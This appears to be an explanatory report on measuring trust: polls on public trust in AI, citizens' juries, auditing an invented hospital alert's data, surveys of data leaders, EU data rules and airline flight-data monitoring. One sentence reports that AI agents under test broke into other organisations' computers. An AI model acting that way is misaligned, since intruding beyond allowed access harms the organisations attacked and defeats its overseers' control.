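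Other answers in the same two polls did change. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. Americans apparently came to think worse of AI's effects and its makers, while their opinion of the information it provides stayed the same. A pollster who asked only one of these questions could have reported either stability or a sharp decline, depending on the question.

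Gillespie and colleagues compared survey results from 17 countries in 2022 and 2024. The share of respondents willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who considered the systems trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The first survey took place just before the release of ChatGPT, and the researchers think people have since seen more of AI's limitations. Respondents in 2024 may also have had different systems in mind than those in 2022, although the comparison excludes the generative AI version of the questions.

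Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, found that trust in particular products, including ChatGPT and Google's assistant, Gemini, rose over a year in nearly every market it tracked. It calls Japan a case study in rapidly growing trust, yet Japan had the largest fall in Gillespie and colleagues' comparison, from 43% willing to rely on AI systems to 21%. The two surveys covered different periods and used different questions, and people can distrust AI in general but trust the one assistant they use every day.

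In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. The repeated questions in these surveys don't show whether trust then fell. Quinnipiac's second poll was in March. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on three American surveys from 2025, and only the November survey asked about trust in AI's information. YouGov's British poll found that AI companies were unpopular in the autumn, but it doesn't show whether they became so over the summer. American voters already viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI negatively in May, by margins of 20 to 42 points. Pollsters could find out whether trust fell by repeating a question from before the summer word for word.

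### Using AI without trusting it

The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, but trust in its information did not change. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called this difference between use and trust a striking contradiction. AP-NORC (2026), the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that daily chatbot use also grew, from 6% of American adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026.

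Among American adults, 51% have used AI for research but only 21% trust it most of the time, so at least 30% must have used it without trusting it that much. A person may ask a chatbot for ideas, check the answer elsewhere and lose nothing if it is wrong. The 51% also includes anyone who has ever tried AI for research, while trusting it most of the time is a high standard.

Patients seldom have the same freedom to try a system and check the result. Quinnipiac asked Americans to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would want to rely on the AI alone and 14% on a human alone, while 81% preferred both. Brian O'Neill, another Quinnipiac computer scientist, interpreted this as a lack of trust, but the figures also mean that 84% wanted AI to help read their scans. People may want both because each can catch the other's mistakes, or because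 they want a person to be responsible for the result. The question can't separate these reasons.

### Citizens' juries and opting out

Unlike a survey, a citizens' jury records what people think after they have learned about a system. The organisers choose perhaps 12 to 25 residents by lot, usually balancing them by age, sex and background. Over several days the jurors hear evidence, question witnesses, deliberate and make recommendations.

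The invented hospital might convene a jury of 20 residents and tell them how often the alert is wrong and what the managers do with its counts. A nurse, a manager, the maker and a patients' group could each give evidence. The jury might accept the alert on condition that nurses keep checking patients it has not flagged, and refuse to let the maker have any records without consent. The hospital could not learn of either condition from the survey's 34% figure.

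However, a jury cannot replace the survey. A vote of 13 to 7 among 20 people has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, which is too wide to estimate the town's opinion. Jurors are meant to learn from the evidence, but as they do, they stop being typical residents, so their votes are a weaker guide to what everyone else thinks. The organisers can also influence the verdict through their choice of witnesses. The hospital should publish the evidence and record the jurors' opinions before and after they hear it.

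Behaviour is a third source of evidence. Suppose the hospital writes to 1,000 patients saying it will send their records to the maker unless they object, and 60 object. The managers can't conclude that the other 940 trust the maker, since many will not have read the letter or will have put off replying. If the hospital had asked for consent instead, those patients' silence would have counted as refusal. Changes over time are more informative. If objections jump from 5 a week to 80 after a newspaper story about leaked records, the story has probably damaged trust. Patients can express distrust this way only if they have a choice, and the invented hospital offers them none about the alert itself.

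### Higher trust or greater trustworthiness

Some organisations study public trust because they want to raise it. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, treats trust as a way to speed up AI adoption. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, the think tank recommends a national programme of education and outreach to build public confidence. It bases this partly on polling in which regular users of AI tend to trust it more. Gillespie and colleagues also found a correlation between trust and use, of 0.48, but they warn that their data can't show cause. Using AI may make people trust it, or people who trust it may use it more.

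The objection to this aim is that organisations should try to deserve trust rather than increase it. The invented hospital might raise trust in the alert from 34% to 50% with a poster campaign, but the alert would still miss 10 patients a week. Patients who trusted it more might also be slower to call a nurse when they felt worse. On this view, a low trust figure can be good news. The Hill's *Many Americans share mistrust of artificial intelligence* reported that Quinnipiac's pollsters called the result "reassuring" when they first found in 2025 that most Americans trusted AI information only sometimes or hardly ever.

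Defenders of measuring trust can reply that people may distrust a technology that deserves trust, and that this distrust does harm. IPS Journal's opinion article *Tech’s own goal* gives the example of genetically modified food. About 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe, but the share of Americans who agreed had fallen to 27% by 2020. The article argues that such trust depends on confidence in the institutions that develop, sell and regulate a technology. Even if its alert works well, a hospital could lose patients' cooperation because of how it handles their records, and it might not learn why without a survey.

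The reply justifies measuring public trust but not maximising it. A more useful aim is for trust to follow the evidence. To test whether it does, the hospital could ask a random half of the residents how much they trust the alert as it is, with 80 of 100 warnings right, and ask the other half about an imaginary version with only 50 right. If both halves trusted their version equally, a later rise in trust from 34% would not be evidence that residents had noticed an improvement in the alert's accuracy.

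## Measuring a company's trust in its data

A measure of a company's trust in its data should compare what managers think of the data, and how willing they are to act on it, with how good the data is. The gap between them measures how well calibrated the managers' trust is. Managers who overrate their data will act on its errors, as the British Post Office did when it prosecuted branch managers over false shortfalls in its Horizon accounting system. Underrating the data will lead them to spend money checking records that are fine.

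*Beyond accuracy* (Wang and Strong, 1996) describes an investment firm whose information managers thought their data was perfect, by which they meant accurate. They may have been right about its accuracy, but the people who used the data needed more than that. They couldn't tell where some of it came from, and some of it reached them too late for their work. Some servers held sums of money with no indication of the currency or of whether the figures were in thousands or millions.

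### What makes data good

Wang and Strong define good data as data that is fit for use by the people who use it, so they asked such people what mattered to them. In a first survey, 25 people working in industry and 112 MBA students with work experience helped to produce a list of 179 properties. In a second, 355 MBA graduates rated the importance of 118 properties. Wang and Strong used a statistical method that groups items with similar ratings to reduce the 118 to 20 dimensions. They then had 30 other people sort the dimensions into categories, dropped five, and arrived at 15 dimensions in four categories:

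- intrinsic quality, which covers accuracy, objectivity, believability and reputation
- contextual quality, which covers relevance, timeliness, completeness, the amount of data and the value it adds
- representational quality, or whether the data is concise, consistent in format and easy to interpret and understand
- accessibility, or whether the right people can get at the data and the wrong people can't.

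Wang and Strong had expected completeness to be grouped with accuracy, but only four of the first 18 sorters put it there, while 12 grouped it with relevance. Their choice makes sense, because whether a record is complete depends on the task. In the invented hospital, a record without the patient's weight is complete for the alert, which doesn't use weight, but incomplete for a pharmacist who needs the weight to calculate a dose.

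The ratings came from American graduates of one university's MBA programme, and only 24% of those who received the questionnaire returned usable answers. Nurses or engineers might have ranked the properties differently. A bigger problem for measuring trust is that the properties include both opinions about data, such as believability and reputation, and facts about it, such as accuracy. If a company averages all three into one quality score, it can't see how far people's opinion of the data differs from its actual accuracy.

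Four dimensions are enough to begin an audit of the invented hospital's records.

| Dimension | What it means | A fault in the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The value matches reality | The record gives a pulse of 58 when it was 85 |
| Completeness | Every value the task needs is there | Nobody entered the breathing rate |
| Timeliness | The value arrives soon enough to use | A blood pressure taken at 2 pm reaches the record at 5 pm |
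| Consistency | Values agree across records and systems | The bed list and the patient's record name different wards |

*Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, has a longer list of 23 characteristics, including accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness. Several of the others, such as balance, diversity and representativeness, matter most for a whole collection of data. If all the records in a collection come from the day shift, for example, every one might be correct and the collection still be useless for predicting what happens at night. Checking records one at a time would not reveal this. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has the same text, and national standards bodies in 34 countries had to withdraw any conflicting standards by November 2025.

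ISO/IEC also include traceability. Wang and Strong had dropped it, along with four other dimensions, because their sorters couldn't agree where it belonged and the graduates hadn't rated it highly. Traceability depends on provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it. For a pulse reading in the hospital, the provenance would show whether a monitor or a nurse supplied the number, when, and whether any software later changed it. If the software filled each gap with the patient's previous reading, the patient's record would look complete, and the managers could tell only from its provenance that some of the readings were copies.

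Provenance helps people find faults, but it may not make them trust the data more. In *Trust in data engineering*, Oppold and Herschel say they know of no study that tested how provenance relates to trust, although researchers often name it as a way to judge whether data deserves trust. They added explanations to one step of data preparation in a credit-scoring example, and their results suggest that the explanations may not have fostered trust. They also criticise researchers who calculate a "trust score" from, say, how far several sources agree, without checking that it corresponds to anybody's trust. Such a score may measure the factual side well, but it can't replace asking managers whether they trust the data.

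### Auditing the records

An audit should start from a decision, because data quality depends on how the data is used. The invented hospital's managers use the weekly counts of warnings to decide how many nurses each ward needs, so the auditors list the five fields that affect those counts. Four are the readings that the alert uses (pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and laboratory results). The fifth is the patient's ward, because a warning filed under the wrong ward makes one ward look busier than it is and another quieter.

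Before anyone looks at a record, the auditors ask the managers two questions:

- Out of 100 records, how many do you expect to have a late or missing value?
- How many would there have to be before you stopped using the counts to move nurses?

If the auditors waited until after the audit to ask managers how many faulty records they expected and how many they would tolerate, the managers could easily persuade themselves that they had expected the result or could live with it. For example, managers might say before the audit that they expect 2 faulty records in 100 and would stop using the counts at 10.

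The auditors then draw 400 records at random from the past month, including nights and weekends, and check each one against its original source. The source for a pulse may be the bedside monitor's memory, and for a blood test it may be the laboratory's own system. A second copy of the hospital's database would not work, because it repeats any mistakes in the first. If a nurse typed in a reading that no machine stored, the auditors have nothing to check it against. They can only take new readings alongside the nurses for a few days, and nurses may record more carefully while being watched.

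Suppose 28 of the 400 records have a late or missing value. That is 7%, and the formula for a poll's margin of error gives 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93/400), or 2.5 percentage points. The true share is therefore probably between 4.5% and 9.5%. The managers expected 2%, so they underestimated the share of faulty records by about 5 points. But even the top of the range is below the 10% at which they would stop using the counts, so they can reasonably keep using them for now, with a more accurate idea of how many records are faulty. The auditors would need four times as many records to halve the margin.

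Wrong values are a separate problem from late or missing ones. Suppose each of the five fields is correct in 97% of records, and errors in one field are independent of errors in the others. Then all five fields are correct in 0.97⁵, or about 86%, of records, and about 14 records in 100 contain at least one error. A manager who hears "97% accurate" may assume that only 3 in 100 do.

Errors are seldom fully independent, because a tired nurse or a broken monitor may spoil several fields at once. If the errors always fell in the same records, 97% of records would be entirely correct, and if no record had more than one error, 85% would be. The auditors should therefore count the fully correct records directly and ask the managers about whole records, so that the count and the managers' estimates refer to the same thing.

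A sample of records also can't reveal patients who have no record. To find them, the auditors have to choose occupied beds at random and look for each patient's readings in the database.

### From a late reading to a wrong decision

The rate may be much higher in one ward than the overall figure of 7%. Suppose 80 of the 400 records come from the surgical ward, including 20 of the 28 with late or missing values. The rate is then 25% on the surgical ward and 2.5% everywhere else. With only 80 records, the margin of error on the 25% is more than 9 percentage points, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

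The alert cannot respond to missing readings, so it sounds less often on the surgical ward than it should. The managers see few alerts, conclude that the ward is quiet and move a nurse elsewhere. The remaining nurses fall further behind with their readings, the number of alerts drops again, and the managers take this as confirmation that they were right. This would happen even if every value in the database were accurate. The managers set their 10% limit for the whole hospital, but they would have done better to set one for each ward.

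The fault could spread if the hospital sends its records to the alert's maker. A new version trained on them might treat a missing reading as a sign that the patient is well. A nurse can correct a late entry in a minute on the day, but once the maker has trained a new version on thousands of such entries, someone has to notice the pattern, trace it to one ward in one hospital and retrain the system. Provenance would make the tracing much easier.

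### What surveys of data leaders measure

Surveys that ask managers about their data measure only what the managers believe, and companies that sell data-management software sponsor some of the best known. For the *2026 State of Data Integrity and AI Readiness* (2026), Drexel University's LeBow business school and Precisely, which sells such software, surveyed 505 data and analytics leaders at large companies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany in the second half of 2025. Of these leaders, 67% had high trust in the data their organisation uses for decisions. On each of eight dimensions, including accuracy, completeness and timeliness, between 57% and 67% rated the quality of their data as high or very high. Yet 29% said that difficulty measuring quality kept them from having high-quality data, more than chose any other obstacle. Some of the high ratings may therefore be based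 on little measurement.

In the same survey, 88% of leaders said their data was ready for AI and 43% named data readiness as an obstacle, so at least 31% gave both answers. Both figures are opinions, and nobody inspected the data, though Drexel LeBow and Precisely call this a gap between confidence and reality. The two answers may not conflict. On a similar question about governance, the 87% who felt prepared included people who felt only "somewhat prepared". If the data question worked the same way, a leader could reasonably consider the data somewhat ready and still an obstacle.

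The share with high trust was only 33% a year earlier, but trust almost certainly didn't double. The earlier survey, by Drexel LeBow and Precisely (2024), covered 565 data professionals, of whom more than half were not managers and 53% worked at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. The later survey covered only leaders, at larger companies. Drexel LeBow and Precisely say the change in respondents probably explains many of the differences between the two years. The share who considered their data ready for AI rose even more, from 12% to 87%. Leaders may think better of data than the people who work with it, as IATA found with safety culture, but the change in company size could also be responsible. A company can find out whether its managers trust its data more than the staff who enter it by asking both groups the same questions.

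The sponsor's interest is clearest in its advice on data governance (the rules and responsibilities for looking after data). Of leaders whose companies had a governance programme, 71% reported high trust in their data, compared with 50% of those whose companies had none. The leaders in the first group may run those programmes, and so be partly rating their own work. Companies with better data may also be the ones that can afford a programme.

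Precisely's *Data Governance Turns AI Ambition into Trusted Outcomes* gives data chiefs some evidence to put before their boards. Among leaders whose companies had both a data strategy and a governance programme, 72% reported high trust in their data, while none did at companies with neither. But only 12% of the 505 leaders, or about 61, had no governance programme. Of these, 50% reported high trust overall, and 61% of those with a data strategy did, so the group with neither must have contained about 11 people. A result of none out of 11 is quite compatible with a true share of one in five.

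Informatica's *New Global CDO Report Reveals Data Governance and AI Literacy* (2026) announced a survey of 600 data leaders in America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Informatica, which belongs to Salesforce, sells data-management software. In the survey, 65% of the leaders believed that most or nearly all of their employees trusted the data used for AI, while 57% saw unreliable data as a key barrier to taking AI projects beyond the pilot stage. Informatica calls the combination of high trust with poor skills and weak governance a "trust paradox", and its *CDO Insights 2026* (2026) argues that this combination gives companies a false sense of security.

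That may be so, but the 65% figure is based on what leaders believe about their employees' trust. Informatica did not survey the employees or measure the data, so we can't tell from the survey whether the employees' trust is too high. To find out, a company would have to survey its employees and audit its records. It might find that they are right to trust the data in one department but not in another.

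### How people inside a company come to trust a number

People in a company often have to decide whether to trust a figure before anyone has audited it. In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) studied how people do this at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DeepNetwork. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, on a team of eight to eleven people. The two researchers followed several projects, including one to predict which customers would leave.

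Passi and Jackson found four recurring sources of doubt. People could disagree about what an apparently clear number meant, how far to believe a counterintuitive result, whether the data was credible, and whether they could rely on a model whose workings they couldn't follow. Data scientists dealt with some of these doubts by reproducing models and results. Experts with different standards discussed other doubts and had to agree on whether a system was good enough to use. Passi and Jackson conclude that people achieve trust in data science together, so that they can act despite uncertainty, and that performance figures alone don't produce it.

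The study covered only one company, and one of the researchers worked there, which gave him a close view but perhaps also his colleagues' assumptions. It also took place years before companies used generative AI. Later research has extended the point about people. Kross and Guo (2021) interviewed ten data scientists in industry and academia about their work with clients, and found that this work starts with building trust before the project begins. In the invented hospital, the managers might trust the weekly counts mainly because they trust the analyst who presents them. If she left, their trust in the counts could collapse even if the data didn't change. A questionnaire for managers should therefore measure trust in the analyst and trust in the counts separately.

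The survey should go to more than one kind of manager. The finance director may trust the counts because they add up, while the head nurse knows that the surgical ward enters its readings late. Averaging their answers would hide that the head nurse knows about a problem the finance director needs to know about.

A company can check what its managers say against what they do. Wang and Strong mention a New York bank whose database on credit risk was only 60% complete, so anyone who used it had to double-check. The hospital could list its last 20 decisions about staffing and note whether the managers followed the counts, overruled them or first asked the wards for a recount. If they asked for a recount before 12 of the 20, they were monitoring the data rather than relying on it, whatever they said in the questionnaire. The recounts would also take nurses' time, which the hospital could compare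 with what it would take to get the readings in promptly.

### Sharing data with another company

A company that uses another's data usually can't check it against the source. In Drexel LeBow and Precisely's survey, 37% of leaders whose companies use third-party data reported problems with its quality, 33% with privacy and 32% with compliance. The company can still check the part that overlaps with its own knowledge. If the invented hospital receives records from a nearby clinic, it can compare them with its own for patients both have treated. Those patients may be sicker than the rest, and their records more thorough, so the comparison could make the clinic's data look better than it is. For the other patients, the hospital depends on the clinic's honesty and the provenance it supplies.

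A company that gives its data to another takes a different risk, because once the data has left, it can't easily see what happens to it. The hospital's managers face this when the maker of the alert asks for patient records. The three judgements in the model of Mayer and colleagues help to separate their worries:

- Ability: can the maker keep the records secure?
- Integrity: will it use them only for the purpose it has agreed to?
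- Benevolence: would it use them against the hospital's interests, for instance by raising its prices once the hospital depends on a product that learned from its patients?

Managers could be confident in the maker's security and still worry about its prices, so the hospital would learn little from asking only, "Do you trust the maker with our data?"

To check the facts, the hospital can ask for the results of security tests, look up past leaks and insist on a contractual right to inspect. It can also add a few fictitious patients to the file, each with an email address used nowhere else. If an advertisement arrives at one of those addresses, somebody has leaked or misused the file. If none arrives, the hospital learns less, because most kinds of misuse don't involve emailing patients.

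The data that managers are willing to send is also some evidence of how much they trust the maker. They could send full records, records without names or only monthly totals. Managers who say they trust the maker completely but send only totals may be less confident than they claim. They may also be obeying privacy law, so someone should ask them why.

The maker has to trust the hospital's data. If the hospital knows that a quarter of the surgical ward's records have late or missing values but doesn't tell the maker, the maker will trust the records more than it should.

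### The EU's rules on data

The European Union's AI Act will require the developers of many systems to examine the factual side. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the Act's rules on data for "high-risk" systems, as amended up to 27 July 2026. Developers must manage how they collect and prepare data, and know where it came from and, if it is personal, why it was originally collected. The maker of the invented alert would therefore need the provenance of the hospital's records as well as the records themselves. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measures, look for gaps in it, and check for biases that could harm people, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as they did on the surgical ward.

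Developers must use data that is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's summary on the same page, which is not legally binding, leaves out this qualification, so a manager who read only the summary might think that one late reading breaks the law. The article sets no maximum error rate. Like Wang and Strong, it ties quality to purpose, so a developer would have to explain why 7% is or isn't acceptable for a particular use.

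Article 10 applies to the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system, not to the readings that nurses enter once it is running. If the alert followed fixed rules instead of learning from data, the article would apply only to its test data. A maker could therefore comply fully and still have an alert that performs badly on a ward where readings arrive three hours late.

The article isn't yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the duties will now apply to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the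 date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028. The hospital alert would probably belong to this later group, as a medical device. Until then, a hospital that wants to know what data the alert was trained on will have to make the maker's disclosure of it a condition of purchase.

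## Measuring operators' trust in how data about their work is used

A system that advises operators usually also records what they do, because nobody can tell whether the advice helped without knowing how they responded. In the invented hospital, the maker needs to know which warnings nurses dismissed to find out why. But the same log shows which nurse dismissed each warning, and a manager could use it to judge that nurse.

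Fear of being judged can make the data misleading. Suppose nurses dismiss 20 of every 100 warnings, then start to worry that managers count dismissals against them. They begin calling a doctor about warnings they believe are false, and dismissals drop to 5 in 100. The alert is no more accurate than before, but if its maker treats dismissals as false alarms, it will conclude that the alert has improved. Nurses who are afraid may also stop reporting their own mistakes. Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, and their arrangements show what employees may want in return for being recorded.

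### How airlines monitor flights

*Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, describes the usual arrangement for monitoring flight data. Sensors record an aircraft's speed, engine settings and many other values on every flight, and the airline regularly collects the recordings. Software searches them for values beyond a set limit, such as a roll of more than 45 degrees. A team that includes pilots checks whether each event is real. For example, an aircraft may seem to have strayed from its approach path when it was properly switching to a parallel runway. The team looks mainly for patterns across many flights, such as steep descents at one airport.

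The airline hides anything that could identify the crew. Only a "gatekeeper", normally a captain chosen by the pilots' union, can link a flight to its pilots, and only for a limited time. If an aircraft rolled by more than 60 degrees, the gatekeeper might ask the crew what happened, but nobody may approach a pilot without the gatekeeper's agreement. Managers can learn that steep turns are becoming more common without learning who flew them. The programmes are voluntary. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, a 2026 statement, counts 57 companies with one and 4 waiting for approval.

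### Why pilots report their own mistakes

A recorder can show that a pilot landed too fast, but airlines depend on pilots to tell them why, for example because an instruction was confusing. The US National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) says that US airlines must have a confidential, non-punitive reporting system for employees. NASA also runs a national system, which received more than 106,000 reports in 2023. It publishes the reports without identifying details, which protects the people who wrote them but makes it harder for researchers to investigate a particular incident.

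Voluntary reporting depends on a just culture, which protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who break rules deliberately. Pilots who expect punishment have reason to keep quiet about any mistake that no recorder captured.

A large number of reports is weak evidence of trust, because fear can also lead pilots to report. Kevin Slovinski, a captain who chairs a safety group at the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, discusses this in ALPA's *Collaboratively Innovating Safety Today for the Safe Air Transportation System of Tomorrow* (2025). He thinks many pilots would describe their airline's reporting programme as a way to protect their licence after an honest mistake, although its main purpose is to find hazards. A pilot who suspects that an error is already on the recorder may hurry to report it for that protection.

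### Where the promise ends

Airlines and pilots' associations told the FAA that they would stop taking part in flight-data monitoring unless it put its protection from enforcement into regulation. The FAA did so in its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), under which it will not use data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA can withdraw its approval of a programme if the airline fails to correct a safety problem. The airline's pilots then lose the protection for later flights, even though the failure was not theirs.

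The 2001 rule binds only the FAA. Other law and an airline's agreement with the union determine whether the airline may discipline a pilot. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, writes that federal law also forbids airlines to use recorder data for discipline, but the rule contains no such ban. A pilot who thought the rule covered airlines would expect more protection than it gives.

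The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* protects reports sent to NASA, except those about accidents or criminal offences. The FAA also withholds flight data from people who request it under freedom-of-information law. AVweb's *FOQA* lists fear of lawsuits among the reasons for resistance to flight-data monitoring. A survey of pilots should therefore ask about the regulator, the airline and the courts separately.

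### When AI analyses the records

Machine learning can find behaviour that nobody thought to look for, unlike traditional monitoring, which finds breaches of preset limits. The National Academies describe a NASA algorithm from 2008 that learned pilots' normal sequences of button presses from thousands of flights. It picked out a pilot who had pressed the autopilot switch repeatedly 16 minutes, 4 minutes and 1 minute before landing. An expert confirmed that the pilot had been confused about what the autopilot was doing. An airline could use such a finding to improve training or to decide that the pilot was incompetent.

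The committee thinks airlines could use such methods much more. It also warns that measures of human performance, including audio and video recordings, raise serious concerns about privacy and labour relations, and that people can easily misinterpret raw data out of context. Before airlines and unions contribute sensitive data to America's national sharing programme, they generally want to know who will see it and what analysts will do with it. The committee adds that without strong protection, they might choose not to collect some of it.

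In the same ALPA article, NASA researchers describe their work on combining flight data with pilots' written reports and voice recordings. The combination should explain events better than any one source. But it might also make a pilot identifiable when no single record would, so removing names from each record may not be enough to keep pilots anonymous.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) collects the views of about 240 aviation professionals who met in Brussels in the summer of 2026 to discuss AI and safety data. The discussion paper, which is not agreed guidance, warns that employees may lose trust if they see AI analysis as surveillance, or if their employer uses safety data for another purpose. It suggests that companies define acceptable uses and explain them to staff before introducing a tool, and set limits for the tools they already have. It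 also suggests using data on pilots' behaviour for coaching rather than "inappropriate" discipline, but doesn't explain what discipline would be appropriate or who should decide. Unions might have pressed for an explanation, but the Foundation doesn't mention them in its list of the groups represented at the forum.

The forum also considered how AI can reinforce uneven reporting. If pilots at one airport report freely and pilots at another are afraid to, a system that learns from their reports may rank the second airport as safer. The discussion paper contains no figures on how many employees feel watched, so an airline that wants to know has to ask its own employees.

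### Sensors in the workplace

Evidence from outside aviation suggests that workers care who handles their data. *I Trust You Dr. Researcher, but not the Company* (Rousi, Piispanen and Boutellier, 2024) reports interviews with nine people who had worked among sensors, such as cameras and keystroke trackers, for a Finnish research project on wellbeing. All nine said their trust would have been affected if an outside company had handled the data. Six of them might still have taken part, but more cautiously. One interviewee would have wondered about the purpose if the data had gone to "a large faceless corporation, human resources or management", so at least this person was as wary of the employer as of an outside company.

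The nine interviewees were probably more trusting than most workers. They had volunteered for the project, and its leaders chose whom to approach for the interviews. Some of the project's original recruits decided not to share their data, and their views are missing. The project's researchers said they had told participants that the research organisation would not be the final handler of the data, but the interviewers asked about an outside company as a hypothetical case. The answers may therefore not show how the nine reacted to the real arrangement.

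In Rousi and colleagues' other set of interviews, about cameras in the home, 12 of 20 people said they would trust a company that promised to keep the footage on the device. Their summary of the results as showing "low to no trust" in what companies say about data is too strong for these interviews. Most of the 12 did want a further reason to believe the promise, such as the company's reputation or their own research into the company. Pilots also wanted more than a promise, and their unions were strong enough to get a regulation and a gatekeeper.

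### Asking nurses what they expect

A survey to measure this kind of trust should have separate questions about each kind of record, because a nurse may accept one and fear another. The example here is a larger version of the invented hospital, with 120 nurses and 240 warnings a week, which used the alert for 25 weeks before it began to log nurses' names.

| Record | Why the hospital keeps it | Use a nurse may fear |
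|---|---|---|
| Override log: who dismissed which warning, and when | To find faults in the alert | A poor appraisal |
| Reason the nurse typed for dismissing a warning | To learn what the alert overlooked | Evidence at a disciplinary hearing |
| Voluntary report of a mistake | To prevent another one | Punishment for admitting it |
| Responses sent to the alert's maker | To improve the next version | Strangers seeing how she works |

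For each record, nurses would say whether they expect the feared use, and could answer "don't know". An outside organisation should collect the answers, since a nurse who fears her managers is unlikely to tell them so.

Even an anonymous survey can miss employees who are afraid to answer. A National Academies committee reviewed a 2023 survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, run by a neutral third party. Officials had concluded from the results that employees felt free to speak up, but only 37% had responded, compared with 70% or more in similar surveys at the U.S. nuclear regulator. Respondents matched the workforce in their mix of managers and frontline staff, but employees who feared retaliation could still have been the least likely to reply. The committee considers a survey only the first step and says conversations with staff should follow.

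Suppose all 120 nurses answer the hospital's survey, and 48 of them, or 40%, expect the override log to count in their appraisals. The hospital's written policy forbids this. But the managers can't conclude that 48 nurses distrust them until they know how many have read the policy. If 30 of the 48 think the policy allows it, explaining the policy may reassure them. Explaining it won't help with the other 18, who know that the policy forbids it and expect managers to do it anyway.

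The hospital also has to compare the policy with what managers actually do. Someone outside management could read a random sample of appraisals and check who has opened the log. If 3 of 60 appraisals mention overrides, the 18 nurses are right that some managers ignore the policy, and the hospital should deal with those managers before trying to reassure anyone.

The survey could test the accuracy of the nurses' expectations by asking how many appraisals in 100 they think mention overrides. If they typically answered 30, they would be overestimating a real problem, since the sample found 3 cases in 60, which suggests about 5 in 100. The sample is small, but it would be very unlikely to contain so few cases if the true figure were as high as 30 in 100.

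After the survey, the hospital should watch what nurses do. Nurses can't opt out of the log, but if the hospital lets them refuse to have their responses sent to the maker, a rise in refusals may mean trust is falling. They may also work around the log by dismissing warnings under a colleague's name or leaving them for somebody else. The hospital could look for accounts that seem to be in use on two wards at once, and for a rise in calls to doctors about patients who turn out to be well.

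### Why reports might fall

Suppose nurses can also file voluntary reports of mistakes and near misses involving the alert. They filed 12 reports per 1,000 warnings in the 25 weeks before logging began and 7 per 1,000 in the 25 weeks after. At 240 warnings a week, each period had 6,000 warnings, so reports fell from 72 to 42. If the underlying rate had stayed the same and the reports were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the hospital had compared only 1,000 warnings from each period, with 12 reports and then 7, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

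Even when chance is unlikely to explain the fall in reports, lower trust in the hospital is only one possible cause. Nurses may instead have had fewer incidents to report, or less time to report them. The National Academies give no target for the number of reports from pilots, but they say that too few suggest a problem with the reporting process and too many suggest a problem with the work itself. The hospital needs other data to tell these explanations apart.

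| Explanation | Data to collect | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Less trust | The subject of each report, and the use of an anonymous channel | Nurses report fewer of their own mistakes but as many equipment faults, or move to the anonymous channel |
| Fewer incidents | Incidents that reviewers find in a random sample of patient records | Incidents fall as steeply as reports |
| Less time | Staffing, overtime, and reports on matters unrelated to the alert | Nurses file fewer reports of every kind, mostly on the busiest shifts |

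The review of patient records is the most useful check. Suppose reviewers find 30 incidents per 1,000 warnings in both periods. The share that nurses report has then fallen from 40% (12 of 30) to 23% (7 of 30), and the hospital can rule out a drop in incidents as the explanation. If incidents had instead dropped to about 17.5 per 1,000, nurses would still be reporting about 40% of them. Reviewers can only find incidents that left a trace in the records, but this matters less if they miss a similar share in both periods.

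Several causes may combine. Nurses who are short of time may stop filing the reports they fear most and keep filing the safe ones, which would look as if lost trust were the only cause. The hospital could have learned more by switching on the log in a few wards at a time, in random order. If reports fell in each ward soon after its log began, but not in the other wards, a busy winter or a new staffing policy would be an unlikely cause.

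### Employers' reasons and workers' replies

Employers have good reason to monitor people by name. The hospital is responsible for its patients, and a nurse who dismissed all 50 of her warnings in 25 weeks without visiting anyone would put them at risk. Hiding her name from everybody who used the log would protect her but leave patients in danger. Named records can also clear a nurse if a family wrongly accuses her of ignoring a warning, and they can help reveal bad training. Members of the National Academies committee discussed cases in which breaches of flight limits were traced to particular flight instructors.

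Workers can object that the log shows a decision without its context. For example, a nurse may dismiss a warning because she examined the patient five minutes earlier. Luck also affects the numbers. Each nurse answers about 50 warnings in 25 weeks, and on average 10 are false. If the false alarms fall at random, about 7 of the 120 nurses will get 15 or more. Those seven could make the right decision every time and still look careless next to their colleagues.

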